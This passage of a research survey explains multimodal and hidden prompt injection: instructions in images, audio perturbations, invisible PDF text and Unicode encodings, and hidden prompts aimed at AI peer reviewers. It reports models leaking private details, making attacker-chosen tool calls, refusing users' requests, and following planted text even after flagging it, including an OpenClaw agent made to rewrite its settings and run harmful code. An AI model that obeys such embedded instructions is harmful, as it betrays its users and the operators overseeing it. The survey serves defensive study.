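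A filter must find a QR code before it can read the address inside. A phisher can build the code from coloured table cells or block characters, with no image file, or cut it into pieces that the mail program displays side by side, as spammers did with whole messages in 2006. To catch these codes, a filter has to render the email as the recipient will see it and search the result. Once it has the address, it faces the same problem as with link spam, because a new domain or a page on a trusted site has no bad record yet.

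## How models take in instructions from images and sound

A QR code works only if the victim's phone can decode it. Similarly, a language model has to be able to interpret an instruction placed in a picture or recording, but no person needs to read or hear it. Whether the instruction works depends on how the model processes images and sound.

### From pixels to tokens

For a language model, tokens are words or pieces of words. The model replaces each one with a vector, a long list of numbers it can calculate with. A vision-language model turns a picture into vectors of the same kind. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, describe the usual design. A vision encoder, itself a neural network, computes a series of vectors from the picture, typically one for each small square, or patch. A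 second component, the projection, converts them into the form the language model uses for words. They then join the vectors of the typed prompt in one sequence:

$$e_v=f_w\big(f_{\text{vis}}(x_v)\big),\qquad e=[\,e_v\,;\,e_p\,]$$

Here $x_v$ is the picture, $f_{\text{vis}}$ the encoder, $f_w$ the projection and $e_p$ the vectors of the typed prompt. The semicolon means one list follows the other. For example, an encoder that divides a 224 × 224 pixel picture into squares 16 pixels wide produces 14 × 14 = 196 vectors. If the user types a 12-token question, the language model receives 208 vectors, most of them from the picture.

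The model writes its answer $y$ one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on everything before it:

$$P(y\mid x_p,x_v)=\prod_i P(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\,x_p,\,x_v)$$

The typed prompt $x_p$ and the picture $x_v$ have the same role in this formula, which doesn't mark one as an instruction and the other as material to work on. The model has to learn that difference in training, using the markers that separate the system message, the user's turn and tool results. In an ordinary chat, an uploaded picture is inside the user's turn, next to the instructions the model is supposed to follow.

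The model can read words in a picture without a separate OCR program. It learns to connect the shapes of letters with words from the many pictures of signs, pages and screenshots in its training data. Image patches that show a word can then affect the answer much as the typed word would. This is useful when someone photographs a menu, but it also means the model can follow an instruction that a stranger has put in a picture.

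A filter that checks only the typed prompt misses instructions in images or sound. If a user uploads an image of an invoice that contains an instruction and asks for the total, the filter checks only the question. In *Walking the Embedding Space*, Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026) tested a laboratory attack on systems that search a private image collection and answer with a picture. They assumed that the operator screened typed requests, so they typed harmless ones and put their instruction in a submitted image. A single run of 2,500 queries recovered up to 611 different radiology images. The attack worked almost as well with the instruction in the image as with the instruction in the text.

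### From sound to tokens

Early voice systems built on language models transcribed speech first and gave the model the transcript. Any injected instruction had to appear in that transcript, where a text filter could check it. But transcription takes time and loses tone of voice, music and background noise, so many newer models take in sound directly. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the designs in use.

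Some models convert sound into discrete tokens. An encoder summarizes each short stretch of sound as a vector $z$ and picks the closest entry in a fixed list $c_1,\dots,c_K$:

$$k=\arg\min_j \lVert z-c_j\rVert$$

The model then treats the number $k$ like a word in an enlarged vocabulary. SpeechGPT's list has 1,000 entries, and the lists for GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio have more than 16,300. Most of the models that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested don't use a list and instead convert the encoder's vectors directly, as vision-language models do with pictures. One, Kimi-Audio, combines both methods.

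In a voice chat, the user gives instructions by speaking, so developers train the model to obey speech. A recording that the user only wants summarized reaches the model through the same channel, and a voice in it may sound just like a user giving an instruction.

### Who can perceive the instruction

Attacks through pictures and sound differ in what a person would notice, which also affects what a filter can recover.

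| What carries the instruction | What a person perceives | What OCR or transcription recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text in a picture, or clear speech in a recording | The words | The words |
| Text that is faint, tiny or in an unfamiliar place; speech under louder sound | Usually nothing, unless the person looks or listens closely | Sometimes the words |
| Small changes to the pixels or the sound wave | An ordinary picture or recording, perhaps a little noisy | Nothing of the instruction |

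Image spammers had to keep their text legible to people. An attacker who injects an instruction is writing for the model, and a person who reads the message may stop the attack. The attacker can therefore make the text too faint for most people to notice, or use no text at all, as long as the model still responds.

In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues altered pictures and sounds so that two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, followed instructions encoded in them. Chen, Wang and colleagues explain that the altered sound made the model write the instruction into its reply, which then influenced the rest of the conversation. The changes were audible, and the work consisted of a few examples. Bailey and colleagues followed with what they called image hijacks. Liu and Lao (2026) report in *VisInject* that these succeeded at least 80% of the time on LLaVA, with goals that included controlling its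 output and leaking the conversation. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* that the method could not produce a specific string of text when Bailey and colleagues limited how much each pixel could change.

In October 2023, Riley Goodside showed that ordinary text hidden in an image could be enough to control a model's response. According to Vivian (2026) in *AI 黑魔法（10）*, a series of posts on AI security, Goodside wrote an instruction in white on a white picture. The model followed the instruction and replied that it did not know what the picture said, then advertised a shop's sale.

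### Plain text in pictures

A vision-language model can read an instruction in a picture without obeying it, especially when the user has asked for something else. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Repeat-After-Me* on three commercial models from spring 2026 and three open ones. Each of their 100 tasks paired a scanned document with an ordinary question about it, and the attacker could change only the scan.

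In one test, the system message contained an invented person's private details and an instruction not to reveal them. The attack succeeded if the model's answer included a particular detail. In the other, the model had access to a tool, such as one for paying bills, and the attack succeeded only if the model called it with exactly the attacker's settings. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeeded.

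| Goal and method | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Private detail, ordinary written instruction | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Private detail, wording found by automated search | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Tool call, ordinary written instruction | 0% | 9% | 18% |
| Tool call, wording found by automated search | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| The same, with text at the lowest contrast tested | 0% | 0% | 77% |
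| Tool call, best of three pixel-change methods | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Ordinary written instructions mostly failed, so these models did not obey all the text they could read. The much higher success rates came from an automated search in which another model repeatedly rewrote the text based on the target's answers. On the open models, this search reached success rates of at least 82% for both goals.

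The search could make up to 1,600 attempts per task, and a task counted as a success if any attempt worked. The 47% is therefore the share of tasks for which a persistent attacker eventually found a picture that worked, and is a poor guide to the chance that any one picture will work. The researchers' starting text, used once without a search, produced the tool call in 4% of tasks on Claude, 6% on GPT-5.5 and 32% on Gemini.

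An attacker can do the searching in advance, though. Pictures tuned on Claude later produced the tool call in 20% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. When the researchers moved text tuned on one of these models to a different document with a different question, it worked in 30% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested the attack only with pictures in the user's turn. They expect it to be weaker when a picture arrives as a tool result, because developers train models to give tool results less authority.

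The text can also be on a physical object in front of a camera. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed printed instructions in indoor scenes and took more than 200 photographs through Meta's smart glasses. They gave the photographs to 12 models with questions a wearer might ask, such as which way the exit was or whether it was safe to keep walking. In bright light and within two metres, the open model Qwen3-VL-235B followed the printed text in an average of 67% of cases across six kinds of task, compared with 7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When asked about safety near stairs, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each gave the attacker's false reassurance in 61.5% of cases.

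Distance reduced the effect more than lighting or viewing angle did. Between one metre and 2.5 metres, the rate at which Qwen3-VL-235B followed the signs fell from 66.7% to 28.6%, and GPT-4o's fell from 26.2% to zero. A low rate can therefore mean that a model couldn't read the text, rather than that it recognized the instruction as a stranger's. This may be why some of the smaller models in the test did well. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, followed far fewer of the signs than larger models in the same family.

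A filter could also read the words in these photographs. When Li, Wang and colleagues ran OCR on the photographs and blurred the suspicious text, Qwen3-VL-235B's rate fell to about 15% or less on every task.

### Text that people overlook

Making text faint hides it from people but also makes it harder for the model to read. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off by adding instructions to everyday photographs and giving them to GPT-4-turbo. When the text was bright and easy to see, 12 wordings worked between 73% and 100% of the time. When the researchers coloured the text to nearly match its surroundings, the best version worked 64% of the time. When they blended each letter into the background pixel by pixel, the success rate never passed 10%. Shrinking the text also lowered the success rate, and none of 800 attempts worked at the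 smallest size they tried.

These rates are probably higher than an attacker would get in practice, because the model received the photograph with no user question to compete with the instruction. The 64% rate is also for the best combination of wording and colour.

Newer models differ widely in how they respond to faint text. As the table above shows, lowering the contrast reduced the tool-call attack's success rate from 47% to zero on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Very small text also worked far better on Gemini than on the other two models. The experiment can't show whether those two failed to read the faint text or read it and didn't act on it.

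Gemini's result is a problem for filters because an attacker benefits whenever the filter's OCR reads images worse than the model it protects. Spammers in 2006 had a similar advantage whenever OCR software read worse than people did. A program designed for scanned letters may find nothing in a picture that Gemini can read, so OCR recovers overlooked text only some of the time.

People can also miss text for reasons other than low contrast. Li, Wang and colleagues printed some of their signs in Chinese or German, which someone wearing the glasses might see but not understand. They printed others in ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, so an attacker could control when the text appeared. In a 2025 study that Vivian describes, Clusmann and colleagues put instructions on medical images in small or low-contrast type, which a doctor focused on the patient's condition could easily overlook.

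### Changes to pixels

An attacker with a copy of a model can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would shift the model's answer, then adjust the whole picture to get the answer they want. The result may look like the original with slight noise. It contains no letters, so better OCR would not help detect it. Commercial developers don't release the copies needed for this calculation, so attackers make the changes using open models and hope they also work on commercial ones.

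Liu and Lao pointed out that tests often count any changed answer as a success. They made 147 altered versions of seven pictures, showed them to four open models with ordinary questions, and compared 6,615 pairs of answers to the original and altered versions. The answer changed in 66.4% of the pairs, but anything resembling the attacker's chosen content appeared in only 50 pairs (0.756%), and the exact phrase appeared in two. One model, BLIP-2, never changed its answer, while the other three changed theirs more than 99% of the time. Most of the few successes came from pictures that looked like screenshots or documents.

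Yang and colleagues report nearly the same success rate, 66.36%, for a much harder attack. In their test, the model had to carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's, and the attacker had no access to the target model. But the attacker knew the user's exact question and the original picture, and could design the changes for that pair. Liu and Lao's attacker needed one pattern to work across many questions. Their test is closer to the situation of someone who posts a picture on a website, who usually doesn't know what a visitor will ask about it.

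Ding and colleagues tried to make commercial models describe a picture with a sentence of the attacker's choosing. They succeeded 74% of the time on GPT-4o, 53% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 2.5 and 7% on Claude 4.5. Their standard was lenient, however, because another model rated the similarity between the answer and the target sentence, and any score above 0.3 counted as success. The average score on GPT-4o was 0.339. The attack was better at making GPT-4o give a short wrong answer to a question. It succeeded 82% of the time, with an average similarity of 0.82, but only 2% of the time on Claude.

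The changes in that study also included a very faint copy of the attacker's text. Without it, the rate for the chosen sentence on GPT-4o fell from 74% to 54%, so part of the effect came from letters that people overlook.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues tried three pixel-change methods, including the one by Ding and colleagues. On the three newer commercial models, that method produced the private detail in at most 1% of tasks and the exact tool call in at most 10%. The other two methods never worked. These results don't contradict the earlier one, because the models were newer and the goals stricter. But they suggest that written text is currently more dangerous than pixel changes for causing harmful actions by strong commercial models.

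### Changes to sound

Small signal changes have worked better in audio, at least on open models. Chen, Wang and colleagues altered recordings of speech, music and other sounds and tested them on 13 open models. The attacker had a copy of each model but didn't know what the user would say or type. On requests that the researchers had not used to prepare the recordings, the average success rate for each kind of misbehaviour was between 79% and 96%. The misbehaviour included refusing the user's request, spreading false information and misusing tools. SpeechGPT was the exception, with rates between 15% and 42%. The researchers attribute this to its short list of sound tokens, which leaves an attacker fewer possibilities to search.

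They disguised the changes as the natural echo of a room, and measured how much else they had altered by the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\text{power of the altered recording}}{\text{power of the difference from the reference}}$$

The lowest average for any type of recording was 28.6 decibels, so the difference had about 1/700 of the recording's power. This figure excludes the echo because the reference already had an ordinary echo added. A listener might hear the echo but would probably assume it came from the room.

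A transcript of such a recording contains the words a person would hear and none of the injected instruction. Researchers had shown by 2018 that transcription software can be manipulated in similar ways, but a change designed for one model often fails on another. A system that transcribes first and gives the model only the text would therefore stop many of these attacks, but the model would lose everything in the sound that isn't words.

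The researchers also sent their recordings to three commercial voice models, one from Microsoft and two from the French AI company Mistral. For each kind of misbehaviour, they chose 50 recordings that had already worked on an open model.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusing the user's request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
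| Giving false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Delivering a harmful link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Misusing a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The researchers had prepared the recordings on open versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini. Voxtral Small is a larger model that shares its sound encoder with Voxtral Mini, so its lower rates better indicate how well the attack works when an attacker lacks a copy of the target. Two in five of the chosen recordings still led to an unauthorized action on Voxtral Small. Models from companies that publish no open version would be harder targets, since the researchers found that the attack transfers poorly between model families.

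### Demonstrations on working products

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, includes images, audio and video in its 2026 definition of prompt injection, according to Vivian. Researchers and security companies have tried image injections on working products. These trials had no real victims, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often criminals use them.

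Two demonstrations from July 2026 involved pictures that looked harmless. Sood (2026), in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG*, reports that a picture file could make AI coding assistants expose sensitive data. According to TechNews' *惡意程式碼不用藏在程式裡，研究：一張圖片就能讓 AI 助理偷走專案機密* (2026), the attackers benefited because these assistants scrutinize pictures less than code. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, reports that the security company DeepKeep used a picture that looks empty to a person to make a model create an extra administrator account. Neither demonstration comes with a success rate, and DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the threat.

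Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's computer and can answer messages in chat channels. OpenClaw labels messages from strangers as untrusted and tells the model not to follow instructions in them. In a simulation of such a channel, the researchers tried to make the model overwrite one of the assistant's settings files without posting anything that might alert the owner. Typed messages alone never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Combining a typed message with a picture raised the success rates to 90% and 100%, respectively.

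They then sent one of these pictures, with a message, to a real OpenClaw assistant running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and got it to download and run a harmful program. OpenClaw loads the overwritten file into the system message every time it starts, so a stranger's text, which should have had the lowest rank in the instruction hierarchy, gained the highest. It would keep that rank until someone noticed the change and removed the text.

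## Instructions hidden in documents and encoded text

A document gives an attacker more places to hide text than a picture does, because one file can hold several versions of its contents. A PDF stores the page that people see separately from the characters that software extracts when someone searches or copies the text. It may also contain comments, metadata such as a title and keywords, and alternative text describing pictures for people who use screen readers. In 2007 spammers put pictures of text inside PDFs so that people could read words that extraction software missed. Someone hiding an instruction for a language model usually wants software to extract the text without people seeing it.

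### One PDF, two routes

A PDF stores text as numbered codes. A font draws a shape for each code, and often a table lists the letter each code represents. A viewer uses the font, while extraction software uses the table. Liu and Ming (2026) point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that the PDF standard doesn't require the two to agree, so a file can draw an "R" for a code that its table lists as an "A". To help screen readers, the standard also lets a file attach replacement text to a passage. A page can therefore show the word "safe" while some programs extract "fraud".

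A simpler method is to add text that readers can't see. *PhantomLint* (2025) lists several ways to do this, including white text on a white page, extremely small text, text beyond the edge of the page and text with zero opacity. In every case, software can still extract the text from the file.

Suppose a company asks a model to check a 400-euro invoice. The service can extract the file's text and pass it to the model, or render each page as an image for a vision-language model or OCR to read.

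| Content of the invoice | Visible to a person | Reaches the model by text extraction | Reaches the model by page rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed total of 400 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Words in a scanned stamp | Yes | No | Yes |
| White sentence telling AI systems to approve payment | No | Yes | No |
| The same sentence in very pale grey | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes |
| Replacement text of 900 attached to the total | No | With some programs, instead of 400 | No |
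| Metadata, closed comments, alternative text | No | With some programs | No |

A filter has to read a document the same way the model does. Text extraction can leave out words that are part of an image, such as a stamp, while a sentence in white text on a white background is invisible on the rendered page. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) notes that many systems use both the extracted text and the rendered page, in which case the filter needs to check both.

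Liu and Ming made test files for 25 kinds of mismatch between the page and the extracted text. Each file contained a false claim or wrong answer that appeared only in the extracted text. They sent the files to seven commercial services through their developer interfaces, and counted a failure if the model repeated the false content at least once in ten tries. Every service failed on some kinds of mismatch, from 12 of the 25 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. Most failures recurred in at least eight of the ten tries. When the researchers removed the mismatches, the false content did not appear in any of 1,260 runs.

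How a service processed a PDF mattered more than which model it used. In Gemini 3's web chat, none of the 25 mismatches worked on documents of up to 80 pages, which suggests that the service was rendering the pages. At 120 pages, with the false content on the last page, 21 of them worked. The service had apparently switched to text extraction, perhaps because rendering long documents takes a lot of computation, and it gave the user no sign of the change. Three Claude models of different sizes failed on the same 15 mismatches, so they probably share the software that reads PDFs.

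OpenAI's service failed on 18 mismatches with GPT-5.5, three fewer than with GPT-5.4, because text that was off the page, tiny or flattened to zero height no longer worked. The other kinds of hidden text still worked. Liu and Ming used false claims rather than instructions, so their results show which content reaches a model and is treated as part of the document, but not whether the model would follow an instruction placed there.

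### Instructions to AI reviewers

Researchers have put such instructions in their own papers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden prompts in 17 papers from 14 universities in eight countries, according to The Japan Times. The papers were on arXiv, a website where researchers share manuscripts, often before peer review. The researchers had written the prompts in white or extremely small letters, apparently hoping that a reviewer would ask a chatbot to assess the paper.

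Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched arXiv for wording typical of hidden prompts and found 18 papers that contained them. Ten of the prompts were instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend accepting the paper, and two to do both. The other three laid out the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. *Nature* also found 18 such papers, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The true number is probably higher, since an author can hide a prompt in the version sent to reviewers and delete it before posting the paper.

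One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the prompt as a trap for reviewers who broke rules against using AI. Lin found this defense hard to believe, because a trap would work equally well with an instruction that didn't benefit the author.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) responded that month by declaring that hidden prompts seeking a favourable review are scientific misconduct. ICML did not allow its reviewers to use AI, but its *Publication Ethics* says this does not excuse the prompts, just as it is wrong to offer a bribe to a reviewer who is not allowed to accept one. The organizers had found a handful of these prompts in accepted papers. They reported the authors to the conference's board but did not reject the papers, since the conference was about a week away.

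Other conferences were stricter. An author quoted in the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) said that a major conference had rejected a paper before review because it contained a hidden prompt. When Lin checked publishers' policies in July 2025, Elsevier prohibited reviewers from using AI, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it.

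Lin found no hidden prompts in published, peer-reviewed papers at the time, but some have since appeared. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported one in a biomechanics journal paper that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, had retracted. Taylor & Francis said the study had breached its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Retraction Watch also describes a preprint in which Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found a prompt by searching the PDF for the word "ignore". The prompt was inside a figure, in tiny letters exactly the same colour as the graph.

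Conference organizers have also used hidden instructions. ICML 2026 had two policies for reviewers, one of which banned the use of language models. To detect violations, the organizers hid an instruction in every submitted PDF for language models to include two particular phrases in the review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. The phrases appeared in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, submitted by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers.

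NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid prompts in its 2026 submissions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes a reviewer who saw some of them after converting PDFs to Word files. He at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt.

In July 2026, a plaintiff in Connecticut filed a court motion with a hidden instruction, in white 3-point type, for any AI model to agree with him. The judge called it "serious litigation abuse" and barred him from filing electronically, according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026). Masnick and Moody, in *prompt injection*, report that he claimed to be auditing the court's AI systems and that he had hidden more text in his reply to the judge.

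### How much the prompts change a review

Hidden text easily steered older models. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) wrote several versions of a urology paper, some with deliberate flaws, and hid a sentence in white text recommending acceptance. Three small models, including GPT-4o mini, accepted none of the versions without the sentence and nearly all of them with it. The share of reviews that identified every flaw fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. Even when asked for a stricter review, two of the three models accepted every manipulated version.

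Newer models differ greatly in how much hidden prompts affect their reviews. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave 898 conference papers to 12 models, using a font that displayed a harmless notice while the underlying characters spelled out a demand for a positive review. Among papers that had first scored below 8 out of 10, the prompt raised 70.9% to 8 or more with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 1.8% with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 gave lower scores to begin with, so its papers needed larger increases to reach 8. But it raised the score at all for only 9.5% of them, so harsh marking can't explain the whole difference.

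Acceptance rates alone can overstate how well these prompts work. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, reached acceptance rates of up to 100% with simple prompts, but many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers even without them.

An author can also raise a paper's AI review score without hiding anything. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded the visible abstracts of papers and left the science unchanged. The strongest version raised ratings by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. A search for hidden text would find nothing in these papers, and a model that ignored every instruction in a document could still give them higher ratings.

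### Encoded instructions

An attacker can encode an instruction instead of hiding it on the page. This evades a filter only if the filter inspects the encoded text and the model, or a tool it calls, decodes it afterwards. A decoding tool returns plain text that a second filter could check, but if the model decodes the instruction itself, there may be no plain version to check before it acts.

Base64 is a standard way of writing any data in letters, digits and a few symbols. It turns every three bytes into four characters, so an English sentence becomes an apparently random string. Email programs have long used it to send attachments. A filter that looks for suspicious words finds none in the string unless it decodes the Base64 first, which is easy if its makers have planned for it. Simple ciphers, such as replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet, also hide the words. An attacker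 can choose among many schemes, or invent one and explain it in the message, but the filter can read an explanation written in plain text.

An instruction written in a less common language needs no decoding. A model trained on that language can follow the instruction, while a filter trained mainly on English may not recognize it. The attack fails if the model handles the language as poorly as the filter does.

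Invisible characters also hide instructions from people. Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters in the world's scripts, includes some that don't appear on screen. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in three kinds of display and found 130 to be invisible, though other programs may show some of them. One scheme uses two such characters as 0 and 1 and spells each letter with eight of them, so a 12-character instruction takes 96 invisible characters. Another replaces each ordinary letter with its invisible counterpart from a separate block of Unicode.

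*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) used both schemes to hide instructions in trivia questions. Each instruction told the model to give a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often five models gave only that answer, with and without a tool for running code.

| Model | Without the code tool | With the code tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
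| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool helped because the models could write a short program to decode the characters. But in most of the tests, the system message also included a warning that the text contained a hidden instruction, and often directions for decoding it. Without these hints, the models followed at most 1.1% of the instructions with no tool and between 0 and 11% with one. Someone who controls only a web page or an email can't normally write the system message, so these lower figures better reflect an ordinary attack.

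When models had the tool and hints, the scheme that worked best depended on the developer. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in the 0-and-1 scheme and almost none in the special-block scheme, whereas Claude Opus 4 followed all of the special-block instructions. Graves suspects the companies' models split these characters into tokens differently.

Graves sent early results to Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing but does not report that either company changed anything. A filter could delete the characters before the model receives them, though deleting every zero-width character would damage emoji and text in some Indian scripts.

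### Unseen or wrongly trusted

A hidden instruction can succeed because of two separate failures. The filter may never have inspected the instruction in a form it could read, or the model may have given the instruction too much authority. An instruction that gets past the filter does no harm if the model treats it only as content, but a model that obeys strangers' instructions is unsafe even when they are not hidden.

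Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, came close to measuring the second failure by itself. They asked four models from 2025 or earlier to review 180 medical manuscripts. They then added a hidden sentence in white text to each manuscript, demanding the opposite of the model's first recommendation, and asked again. In a third round, they told the model to disregard and report any recommendation it found in the manuscript.

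| Model | Recommendation changed, no warning | Recommendation changed, with warning | Hidden text reported, with warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

DeepSeek reported the hidden text in about 110 of the 180 manuscripts and changed its recommendation in all but one of the 180. So in at least 109 cases, it reported the sentence it had been told to disregard and still changed its recommendation to match. Claude did the same in at least 68 cases. Better detection would not have prevented this, because the models had already detected the text. GPT-4 never reported the sentence, but its recommendations changed so often that it must have received it in many cases. A model's failure to report hidden text is therefore poor evidence that it missed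 the text.

Some of the changes may be due to chance, since the researchers did not have the models review the clean manuscripts twice. The models had accepted most of the papers at first, so about 89% of the hidden sentences argued for rejection, the opposite of what a cheating author wants. Among the 77 that argued for acceptance, the warning cut their success rate from 75% to 40%, so it helped more against the kind of prompt that authors hide.

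ICML's hidden instruction was a milder test of authority. It asked for two phrases that, like a link requested by a web page, don't conflict with what the user asked for, so a literal reading of the instruction hierarchy would allow them. In the organizers' trials, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

A low success rate may only mean that the model couldn't read the instruction, as with printed signs photographed from too far away. That probably explains why most of the models in Graves's test ignored invisible instructions when they had no tool or hints. Comparing differently worded instructions gives better evidence of resistance. Claude Opus 4 had evidently learned to distrust being told to ignore its previous instructions. It followed only 23.9% of the instructions that said this, compared with 32.0% of the plainly worded ones, even though the former always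 came with full directions for decoding.

In a Brazilian case, a court's AI system received the hidden text and reported it. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* says that the text asked for superficial scrutiny of the filing and that the lawyers were fined $16,000.

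## Whether hierarchy training on text carries over to images

A model that can read an instruction in an image must also give it the right priority. Developers teach these priorities mostly with typed examples, and an image of the same words enters the model as different numbers. Before anyone tested whether this training carries over to images, researchers had reasons to expect either result. It should carry over if the model has learned a general rule about who may give instructions, but it may not if the model has learned only what conflicts look like in typed text.

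### Two early expectations

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed mismatched generalization as one cause of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A model learns its abilities from a large and varied body of text, while safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary language. The model may therefore understand a kind of request that its safety training never covered, and answer it as if it had no such training.

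In their clearest example, they took 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests, encoded them in Base64, and asked for the answers in Base64 too. GPT-4 answered 34% of them, compared with 3% of the same requests in plain English. Its greater skill made it open to this kind of misuse. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests because it usually could not decode them, not because it was better trained, and 91% of its replies were unclear.

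Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve this problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They tested only text, but the argument applies equally to a model that has learned to read images. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, a 2026 paper, applies the same idea to combinations of tricks that a model resists when each is used alone.

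The design of vision-language models gave a reason for hope. Whatever the vision encoder makes of a picture, the same language model processes the result together with the typed words. If a request takes much the same internal form whether it arrives as text or as a picture, then training on text should cover both. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested this with unlearning, a method that trains a model away from harmful answers. They used only text, changed only the language model, and minimized

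$$L=-0.5\,L_{\text{harm}}+L_{\text{refuse}}+L_{\text{normal}}$$

$L_{\text{harm}}$ is the model's error in predicting a harmful answer, and the minus sign means training pushes this error up. $L_{\text{refuse}}$ is its error in predicting a refusal of the same request, and $L_{\text{normal}}$ measures how far its answers to harmless prompts differ from those of the original model.

On LLaVA-1.5, an open model, unlearning with text alone reduced the success rate of one set of attacks that combined images and text from 75.7% to 7.5%, and that of another from 37.5% to 1.8%. Unlearning with both images and text reduced the rates only to 28.5% and 21.0%, and could take six times as much computation. However, the comparison is biased towards text because the images came from one narrow collection. Ordinary fine-tuning on a more varied set of images reduced the rates to 7.9% and 6.8%.

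### What text and images share inside the model

Later work confirmed that some protection carries over, but found it easy to weaken. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on three older models that connect vision to language in different ways. After unlearning on text, all three gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of a standard set of typographic images, which are pictures of text. The researchers then made 90 new typographic images in 11 styles, including role play and other languages, which recovered 58 to 69% of the suppressed behaviour, according to the paper's introduction.

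The same paper gives 19.2% as the success rate of typographic attacks before the researchers applied their remedy. The two figures may differ because the paper uses two scoring methods, one of which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if the answer is gibberish. But 19.2% is well above the result on the standard images.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten models for neurons that cause refusals. They replaced the activity of individual neurons with its average on harmless requests and checked whether the model refused less often. For typed requests, they found between 48 and 130 such neurons per model, and neutralizing them together lowered the refusal rate for openly harmful requests by an average of 43 percentage points. The same search with harmful pictures found at most nine neurons per model,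 and neutralizing those had no consistent effect on refusals for new pictures.

The models responded to pictures of words more as they did to typed text. When given a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown in an image, the ten models refused 10% to 93% of the time if the image was a harmful scene, and 61% to 100% of the time if it was harmful text. Once a model has read the words in an image, it can apparently apply the refusals it learned from typed text. This also produces false positives, because the models refused unrelated, harmless questions 11% to 60% of the time when the image contained harmful text.

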